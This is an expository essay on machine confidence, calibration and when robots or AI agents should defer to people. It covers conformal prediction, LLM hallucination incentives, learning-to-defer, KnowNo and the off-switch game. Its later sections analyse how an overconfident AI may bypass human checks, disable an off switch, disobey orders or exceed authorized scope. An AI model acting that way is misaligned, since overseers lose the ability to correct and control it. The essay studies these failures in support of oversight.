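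The 90 percent is an average over all cases. Suppose 80 percent of the objects a robot handles are ordinary and 20 percent are glass. Its sets contain the correct answer 95 percent of the time for ordinary objects but only 70 percent of the time for glass. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds even though the robot does badly with the objects it is most likely to break. An engineer who foresees this can set a separate limit for glass, but not for every possible kind of case. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), earlier work showed that guaranteeing this rate for each particular input is impossible for arbitrary continuous data.

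Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a robot, because pictures from one afternoon share lighting, the robot's own actions affect what it sees next, and a new building may contain objects unlike any in the 99 examples.

### Why language models guess

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and its developers then train it further to be useful. After the first stage, its probabilities can be quite well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The paper attributes the initial calibration to the training objective, because training tends to scale a model's probabilities up or down if that would make them fit the text better.

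Calibration at this stage doesn't prevent false statements. A model with no information about someone's birthday may reasonably spread its probability over 365 dates, but it still picks one when it generates an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

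A model could learn to answer "I don't know" instead. They argue that grading is why models often don't. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way. The tenth may give partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

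Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the others and 70, on average, if it guesses. Developers who choose between models by this score will choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that a wrong answer should lose *t* / (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). The guesser's average score then drops to 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while the honest model keeps its 60. The calculation is the same as in the bridge example, with a wrong answer in place of a fall. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the use and the user.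 Stating a threshold at least lets readers see the value judgement behind the penalty.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that training on human ratings also rewards a confident tone, because people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. The paper doesn't test whether new scoring rules would change how models behave.

The argument is also incomplete because it proves only that guessing is the best policy under such grading. How far a model learns that policy depends on how its developers train it, and they can reward admissions of ignorance whatever the public tests reward. The grading also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess a date and state 1% confidence in it, and that number would not affect its score on a test that marks only the date.

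### Agents on long tasks

An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, to carry out a task over many steps. Its confidence in the next step can differ greatly from its confidence in the whole task.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on three sets of hard research questions. The models could search the web and read pages, and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77 percent, but only 31 percent of attempts eventually succeeded, and the calibration error was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65 percent and the error to 0.34, which is still very large.

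How well confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones changed much more. Final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, while no measure tested at the halfway point exceeded 0.60. An alarm raised at the halfway point whenever confidence was below 80 percent would have been right 68 percent of the time, but about 62 percent of all attempts failed anyway. The same alarm at the end was right 95 percent of the time but caught fewer than half of the failures.

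Li and colleagues' explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one of the three sets, 87 percent of attempts included at least one such change. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It was 70 percent confident when it started by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, but it later dropped that search and found the right man only after changing its approach twice.

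On programming tasks, where commands change files and earlier steps limit later ones, the halfway AUROC was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. That fits the explanation, though the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this gave better results for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent to make it reconsider. Starting again works because reading web pages leaves nothing to undo, but a robot can't use this method after dropping a glass.

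Agents' early confidence might become more accurate with training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the outcome of the whole task to train an agent's confidence at each step, and claims that this gives a reliable early signal. Li and colleagues tested models without such training, so this doesn't contradict their result, but it suggests that training could improve on it.

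*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence lead to severe overconfidence, while tools for verification help keep confidence realistic. A likely reason is that a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas a failed check is hard to mistake for support.

Correcting an agent's confidence afterwards is harder than correcting a picture classifier's. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that temperature scaling was built for single, static predictions, and that each example of an agent's work takes a lot of resources to produce and grade. It proposes a correction that uses the whole course of the task, and claims that the correction works on new tasks without retraining.

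### Robots that join vision, language and action

Zollo and Zemel measured the calibration of four vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for a robot arm. They tested 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 attempts each. These models choose each movement from a list of options and give every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel took the average probability of the options chosen for the first movement as the model's confidence. Calibration errors ranged from 0.046 to 0.381.

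The last column below, calculated from the robots' success rates, gives the Brier score a robot would get if its stated confidence always equaled its success rate.

| Model and task set | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 0.936 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.828 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.972 | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
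| OpenVLA, 10 | 0.532 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The constant, set to the actual success rate, scores better than the robot's own confidence in all 22 combinations. This advantage is unfair because nobody knows that rate before the attempts, but a robot's past record on similar tasks would often be a good substitute. The robot's confidence, averaged over reworded instructions, beats the constant in only 3 of the 12 combinations with published figures, and by tiny margins. Before the first movement, therefore, these confidence values add little information to a simple success rate.

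UniVLA's stated confidence is mostly too low when it is wrong, since a robot that succeeds 97 percent of the time has almost no room to be overconfident. The lowest error in the table may be partly due to chance. With 500 attempts in 12 groups, the plain formula would give even a perfectly calibrated robot with that success rate an error of about 0.03.

The robot's calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or got worse. Research agents showed the reverse pattern, probably because an agent's confidence near the end is about a finished answer, while the robot's is about its next movement. After knocking over a bottle, a robot can be very sure how to move its arm but have no chance of completing the task.

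Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, illustrate the same problem with a gripper. If the people who demonstrated a task opened and closed the empty gripper at random on the way to an object, the robot will be unsure about the gripper, though this makes no difference to success. They therefore train a separate predictor on the outcomes of whole tasks, and judge it by a Brier score for each moment *t*:

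BS(*t*) = average of (confidence at *t* − final outcome)²

The best predictor by this score gives the probability of success from the current situation. In reinforcement learning, this is a value function, the expected total of future rewards, for a task where success earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Confidence and value are the same here only because the score counts nothing but success, so breaking a vase along the way affects neither.

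The link to reinforcement learning means the predictor can be trained to match its own estimate from a moment later and, at the last step, the actual outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues report that it scores better than the failure detector SAFE, even when using the same signals from inside the robot's model. When OpenVLA used the predictor to choose between possible movements, its success rate in LIBERO rose by 15 percent.

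*CAPEX* (2026) uses calibrated confidence to decide when a robot should look again. A vision-language model proposes a series of positions for the arm and estimates the probability of reaching each one, assuming the arm reached the previous ones. The robot corrects these probabilities using its record of which positions it reached and where it stalled. It moves to the first position and continues until the next position's corrected probability is below a threshold, then takes a new picture and plans again. With corrected probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70 and a threshold of 0.8, it would make two movements before looking. But a high probability of reaching a position doesn't mean the robot will complete its task, since the arm could drop a cup and still reach the right position.

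### Unfamiliar conditions

Zollo and Zemel's robots worked in simulation, mostly on the kinds of task they had trained for. Their calibration is likely to be worse in other conditions. For neural networks in general, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites a 2019 comparison which found that both accuracy and calibration get worse when the data differ from the training data.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changes the robot's surroundings mid-task. Every model it tested succeeded less often after the change, and the success rate of MolmoAct2, one of the best, fell from 80.3 to 66.9 percent. The benchmark doesn't measure confidence, but if a robot had been perfectly calibrated before the change and its confidence stayed the same, its calibration error would rise to at least 0.13.

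Temperature scaling wouldn't correct this, because the engineer chose *T* under the old conditions. The conformal guarantee would no longer apply either. A robot that keeps updating its confidence from its own results, as in *CAPEX*, could eventually adapt. It would need about 50 attempts to distinguish a success rate of 67 percent from one of 80 percent with reasonable certainty, and would fail about 16 of them.

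## When a machine should hand the decision to a person

A robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have to learn its limits by failing sixteen times, because it can ask somebody. Asking has a price, though, since people take time to answer and make mistakes of their own. The rule for deferral weighs that price against what the robot could achieve alone:

defer if EU(person decides) − cost of asking > EU(robot decides)

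In the two-room example, the robot earned 100 points for choosing the correct room and lost 40 for choosing the wrong one. If it can ask a person who picks the correct room 98 percent of the time, and asking subtracts 15 points, then asking has an expected value of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 40 − 15 = 82.2 points. When the robot is 70 percent confident in the left room, going there without asking has an expected value of only 58 points, so it should ask.

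Acting alone is worth more than 82.2 only if the robot's confidence is above about 87 percent. This threshold depends on the person and the stakes. A right choice is worth 140 more than a wrong one, and asking subtracts 15, about 11 percent of that difference. The robot should therefore ask when the person's accuracy exceeds its own confidence by more than about 11 percentage points. If the person is right only 80 percent of the time, asking is worth 57, and the robot should go left by itself. If choosing the wrong room lost 1,000 instead of 40, the robot should ask the first person unless it was almost 97 percent confident.

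The rule fails if the robot's confidence is wrong. If the robot reports 95 percent confidence when its true chance of being right is 60 percent, it calculates that acting alone is worth 93 and never asks. On average it gets 44, a little over half of what it would have got by asking. Overconfidence thus makes the robot choose badly and removes its reason to get help.

The robot should also compare asking with looking. The 90 percent camera cost 5 per look, and using it as often as necessary was worth about 87. A robot with that camera shouldn't ask this person unless the cost of asking falls below about 10.

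SRI's 1964 design also had a threshold, but the machine acted at random below it. A random choice between the two rooms is worth 30, about half as much as going left. PLANEX could ask a person for help, but it didn't calculate whether the answer was worth asking for.

### The reject option

Designers of pattern-recognition machines worked on a simpler version of the problem. For example, a machine that reads handwritten digits can reject a doubtful one and pass it to a clerk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

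Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of *c*. If the most probable answer has probability *p*, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the machine should reject the case when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90 percent confident. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models uses the same idea, with "I don't know" as the rejection.

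Chow also found that the error rate can be worked out from the rejections alone. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 makes the machine reject 40 more digits out of 1,000. The machine was between 90 and 95 percent confident about those 40, so it would have misread between 2 and 4 of them on average. An engineer who repeats this for higher thresholds can estimate all the remaining errors without checking any answers. But this works only if the machine is well calibrated. If it is overconfident, the estimate will be too low.

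The constant *c* is a convenient simplification that assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, whatever happens to it next. But a digit that is too smudged for the machine may be too smudged for the clerk. The clerk may also spend most of their time on cases the machine would have got right. If the machine rejects 100 digits at 85 percent confidence, about 85 of its answers would have been correct.

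### Levels of automation

Engineers who worked on remote-controlled machines started from the person's job instead. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with different degrees of automation. Their report became known for a scale of ten levels, from a person who makes every decision to a computer that acts as it sees fit and decides whether to tell anyone. Four of the levels would look like this for the robot with two rooms:

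| Level | What the robot does | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Suggests the left room | It stays where it is |
| 5 | Goes left if the person approves | It stays where it is |
| 6 | Goes left unless the person stops it in time | It goes left |
| 7 | Goes left and reports afterwards | It has already gone |

Unlike at level 5, the robot at level 6 treats silence as consent. Suppose the person is at the screen half the time and, when present, makes the right decision 98 percent of the time. Suppose also that asking carries no penalty. At level 6, the robot averages 77.6, because its decisions are worth 97.2 when the person is present and 58 when it acts alone. At level 5, it does nothing while the person is away, so it averages only 48.6. But if the wrong room loses 1,000, level 5 does better. The robot's unsupervised choices are then worth −230 each, which brings the average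 at level 6 down to −76, while level 5 averages 39. Silence should count as consent only when the robot can be trusted to act alone or when its mistakes do little harm.

The scale describes ways of sharing a job but gives no rule for choosing between them. A single number can also leave out how the work is divided. Sheridan later helped refine the scale by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, a robot might search both rooms automatically but leave the choice between them to a person.

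Handing over control in the middle of a movement is also difficult. In a manipulator system that an MIT student was building in the late 1970s, the operator could take over from the computer by pulling on a control arm. But the control arm and the distant mechanical arm might by then be in different positions, and they had to match before work could continue. A robot that asks for help while holding something heavy over a table has a similar problem, and would do better to ask before lifting.

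### When a question is worth the interruption

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research expressed the choice between acting and asking in numerical terms. He considered programs that share a task with their user, where either can take the next step. His example, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or schedule an appointment. He first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

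Each option has two utilities, one for a user who wants the service and one for a user who doesn't. Horvitz put these on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is 0.5, doing nothing is worth 0.7, asking 0.85 and acting 0.6, so LookOut should ask. Asking remains the best option for probabilities between about 0.29 and 0.86. Below that range LookOut should do nothing, and above it LookOut should act.

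The thresholds depend on the user's attention. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted window is worse for someone who is concentrating on another task, and the same is true of an unwanted question. If concentration lowers the value of an unwanted question from 0.8 to 0.6 and that of an unwanted appointment from 0.2 to 0, LookOut should start asking only at 44 percent. The upper threshold happens to stay at 86 percent. A user in a hurry may lose more if the program fails to help, which makes acting worthwhile at a lower probability.

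Horvitz also avoided some questions to the user by having LookOut do only part of a task. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A robot could similarly carry a box to the right corridor and leave it where a person can easily move it.

He measured how long users read a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that the delay rose with the message's length before levelling off. LookOut used this to time its offers. But the paper doesn't compare how well people worked with and without the thresholds, so it is better evidence that the method can run in a real program than that it helps users.

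### Predicting the person's mistakes

LookOut asked users what they wanted, so Horvitz could reasonably treat their answers as correct. That assumption is much weaker when a person has to judge a fact, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained programs to account for the person's errors as well as their own.

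The program learns from past cases, each with the correct answer and the expert's decision. A classifier produces answers, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking is free, the best policy is to defer when

P(expert is right | case) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right | case)

If deferring always costs the same amount, the problem reduces to Chow's. A designer can also charge for both the expert's mistakes and the expert's time, as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does:

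cost of deferring = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

In the two-room example, α is 140 and β is 15, which gives the threshold of 87 percent again.

Mozannar and Sontag's training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each past case, the program tries to minimise

−log P(correct answer) − (1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0) × log P("defer")

The first term rewards the program for giving a high probability to the correct answer, and the second for giving a high probability to "defer" on cases that the expert gets right. For example, if an X-ray has a true probability of 0.7 of being "healthy", and the expert is right about such X-rays 90 percent of the time, then after ideal training the three outputs are proportional to 0.7 for "healthy", 0.3 for "pneumonia" and 0.9 for "defer". Dividing by their sum gives 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the program defers.

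Mozannar and Sontag showed that training the classifier alone and comparing its confidence with the expert's record afterwards can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. Say that 60 out of 100 pictures are of a common kind that the expert always reads correctly, and 40 are of a rare kind that the expert often misreads. A classifier trained alone has to fit both kinds, and gets 80 percent of the common pictures and 60 percent of the rare ones right. If it defers to the expert on the common kind, the team gets 60 + 24 = 84 right. A classifier trained to complement the expert can be fitted to the rare pictures only. If that raises its accuracy on them to 95 percent, the team gets 60 + 38 = 98 right, although this classifier might do much worse than the first without the expert.

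This improves on a constant cost, but it depends heavily on the record of the expert's decisions. A doctor may have spoken to the patient and know things that are not in the picture. The program can't use that information, and can only learn how often the doctor is right about similar pictures. Mozannar and Sontag's tests included photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays. The X-ray experts were simulated, so those tests can't show how well the method predicts a real radiologist's mistakes.

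Experts also differ, so for a robot on a hospital's night shift, choosing whom to ask may matter as much as deciding whether to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies deferral to varying experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds advice that depends on the expert.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built an early system of this kind for robots that plan with a language model. Their example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The system, KnowNo, works like this:

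1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, as in a multiple-choice test.
3. Conformal prediction sets a limit from labelled examples, and the program keeps every option above it.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, a person picks one of them, or stops the robot if none is right.

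If both bowls pass the limit, the robot asks which one to use. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues set the limit using the lowest score given to any correct step in the task, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence. Labelling 400 examples of such tasks took them about four hours.

The tests of KnowNo on real robots covered two kinds of task. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes but had information about only some of them. In the other, a robot at a kitchen counter had to put objects away or throw them out.

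| Task | Success without help | Success with KnowNo | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 38% | 74% | In 92% of attempts and 58% of steps |
| Kitchen counter | 51% | 76% | In 67% of attempts |

Help roughly doubled the success rate at sorting, but the robot worked without help in only 8 percent of its attempts. With the payoffs from the two-room example, an average attempt is worth 13 without help and 64 with it, so help is worthwhile if the penalty for using it is less than about 50 per attempt. Much of the asking was probably unavoidable, because the robot didn't know the person's tastes and couldn't discover them by looking. A simpler method, which added up the model's uncorrected probabilities, asked for help in every sorting attempt and succeeded about as often.

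The kitchen results also show that asking a person doesn't prevent every failure. The robot ended up with a correct plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because some correct plans failed when it carried them out. The person only answered questions about what to do, so they couldn't help with physical problems such as a weak grip.

KnowNo asks for help more often when its language model is worse. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain letters in multiple-choice tests, the planner still met its target but asked for help 86 percent of the time instead of 67. This is the right way to handle a weaker model if the person is patient enough to answer the extra requests.

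The user gives KnowNo a target success rate, such as 85 percent, but doesn't specify how bad a mistake would be. The same target therefore applies to putting a sweet in the wrong bowl and putting metal in a microwave. With a deferral rule based on expected utility, the robot would ask for help more readily in the microwave case. KnowNo's guarantee also holds only if the person always answers faithfully and correctly, which Mozannar and Sontag's method does not require.

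*When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, from 2026, still uses KnowNo's test for when to ask. Failure detectors such as SAFE, from 2025, offer another test, since an alarm can trigger a request in the middle of a task. How often the robot asks then depends on how familiar the work is. The detector in the earlier example caught 80 percent of failures and gave a false alarm in 10 percent of successes. On familiar tasks, where the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time, it would ask in 24 percent of attempts. On unfamiliar ones, where it succeeds 30 percent of the time, it would ask in 59 percent, so a robot that moves to a new building can need more than twice as much of its supervisor's time.

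Software agents have trouble choosing when to ask a person for help. In Li and colleagues' tests of research agents, where 62 percent of attempts failed, a low-confidence alarm was right 68 percent of the time halfway through an attempt and 95 percent of the time at the end. Suppose each interruption loses 15 points and each rescue gains 40. Interrupting at random then gains 9.8 points on average, interrupting on the halfway alarm gains 12.2, and interrupting on the final alarm gains 23. An agent that only reads web pages should therefore finish before it asks. If an agent might delete files or send money, the final alarm comes too late, and it should ask before those steps, however confident it is about the rest of the task.

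### Tired, slow and trusting supervisors

The rule for deferral assumes the person's accuracy is fixed, but the machine's behaviour can change it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A person in such a job may have to take over with no warning, after hours without practice. Later researchers proposed judging automation partly by its effects on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

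Asking a person too many questions can be as bad as asking too few. Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries and is 90 percent confident about half of them and 60 percent confident about the rest, and that these confidence levels are accurate. If it asks only about the harder half, the person answers correctly 98 percent of the time, and 94 deliveries go right on average. If it asks about all 100, the person gets tired and answers correctly only 85 percent of the time, so the average falls to 85.

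| Policy | Total value of 100 deliveries |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 6,500 |
| Always ask | 6,400 |
| Ask only about the hard half | 8,410 |

Always asking is slightly worse than never asking. The drop to 85 percent is invented, and a designer would need to measure the real one. But a robot that ignores this effect will treat each extra question as harmless, even though the questions tire the person answering them.

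A slow answer can cancel the benefit of asking. At 70 percent confidence, the two-room robot gains 39 points from an immediate answer if asking carries no penalty. If it loses 5 points for each minute it waits, and nothing else, it should ask only if it expects a reply within about eight minutes. A signal usually takes longer than that to travel from Mars to Earth and back, so a robot on Mars shouldn't ask Earth most of the time.

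Asking a person can be worse than letting the robot decide alone if the person trusts the robot's suggestion too much to check it. Suppose a robot is right 60 percent of the time and shows its suggestion when it asks. If the person accepts the suggestion without checking 80 percent of the time, and otherwise decides with 98 percent accuracy, the joint decision is right only 68 percent of the time. After subtracting 15 points for asking, that is worth about 40 points, less than the 44 the robot would have got alone. KnowNo's format, which offers the person several options, may reduce this problem because it doesn't recommend one. A designer could also hide the suggestion until the person has answered.

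### When the machine is unsure what people want

So far the score has been known, and the doubt was about facts. A robot may also be unsure whether its score is right, like the rover whose instructions had never mentioned ice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple game to study whether such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The argument has four premises:

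1. The robot's only goal is to do what is best by the person's standard.
2. The robot doesn't know exactly what that standard is, and thinks the action might be good or bad.
3. The person can't write the standard down, but chooses in accordance with it, and switches the robot off exactly when the action would be bad.
4. Switching off has a value of 0.

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad results. Suppose the action is worth 100 with probability 0.8 and −200 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 80 − 40 = 40. Waiting has an expected value of 80, because the person prevents the bad case. The difference of 40 is again the value of information, with the person's choice as the observation.

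A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead treats a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something bad. If it modelled the person's action as a random event, like lightning, it would gain nothing by waiting for the person to decide.

The third premise is the weakest. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, in good and bad cases alike, waiting is worth 80 − 120*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below one-third. That standard is easy to meet, but it gets harder as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If the robot gives the bad case a probability of only 0.01, the person must be wrong less than about 2 percent of the time for waiting to be better. If the robot is certain that the action is good, any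 chance of human error is a reason to bypass the person.

Sometimes a robot is right to act without waiting for a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot reasons the same way whether or not its certainty is justified, so it also skips the human check when it is wrongly certain, which is when people need that check most. Suppose the true probability of the bad case is 0.2, but the robot estimates it at 0.001, and the person is wrong 1 percent of the time. The robot calculates that waiting would slightly lower its payoff, so it acts at once. Acting gives an average payoff of 40, while waiting would have given about 79.

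Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the incentive to wait when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive = σ² × (how strongly the person's choices follow the value) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The first factor in brackets is the average increase in the chance that the person allows an action for each small increase in the action's value. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks if the person's choices are close to random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the bell curve and this model of human error are usually unrealistic, and shows that the robot's best choice, for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, depends on only five statistics. A designer can use this more general result to decide what to measure, but the robot still needs accurate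 values for all five.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot extremely unsure about what people want, in order to keep it deferential, makes it less useful. It can no longer tell which action to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. So the robot needs to be calibrated about values as well as facts. Calibration about values is much harder to check, because people may never be able to see what a person really wanted in the way they can see which room a box is in.

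A robot can also lose its uncertainty about what people want. In the game, it can learn about the person's standard only from what the person does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Critics describe a related difficulty, the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot judges that it has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no remaining reason to let them correct it. If its original assumptions were wrong, more learning may only make it surer of the wrong answer.

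The person may also lack information the robot has. Someone who wants the medicine delivered might stop a robot that has turned away from the bridge because they can't see that it has collapsed. Even a perfectly rational person could make this mistake, and the robot may be right to predict it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to situations that are only partly visible. The robot could explain itself before it waits, at least when there is time and the person has reason to believe the explanation.

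### Confidence is not permission

All of these calculations let a machine act if it is confident enough. But people also restrict what others may do without claiming to know more than they do. A hospital porter may be 99 percent sure which drug a patient needs and still have no right to open the medicine cabinet. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal safety tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

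A machine that asks a person what to do can still go wrong if it treats the answer as one more sensor reading. Suppose a robot is 99 percent confident that the left room is the correct one, and a person who is correct 98 percent of the time tells it to go right. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence in the left room falls only to 67 percent, so it still goes left. This may be reasonable if the person was giving advice, but if the person was giving an order, the robot has disobeyed it. The robot would be most likely to disobey when it was overconfident.

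Checking permission separately is probably safer than subtracting points for each unauthorized action, because a large enough estimate of the benefit will outweigh any fixed penalty, and that estimate may be mistaken. The program first removes every action that nobody has authorized, then uses expected utility to choose among the rest, which always include asking a person and stopping. Greater confidence can then change which permitted action the machine takes, but can't make an unauthorized one available.

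Requiring permission can do harm, since a robot without permission to open a locked door will leave it shut during a fire. Designers can authorize some emergency actions in advance, as a building's owners do for firefighters, but they won't foresee every emergency. They also have to decide whose permission counts. Learning-to-defer methods select the person most likely to be right, who in a hospital may be a visiting specialist with no authority over the patient. The robot should ask the specialist factual questions, but it has to ask for permission from whoever is responsible, even if that person knows less.
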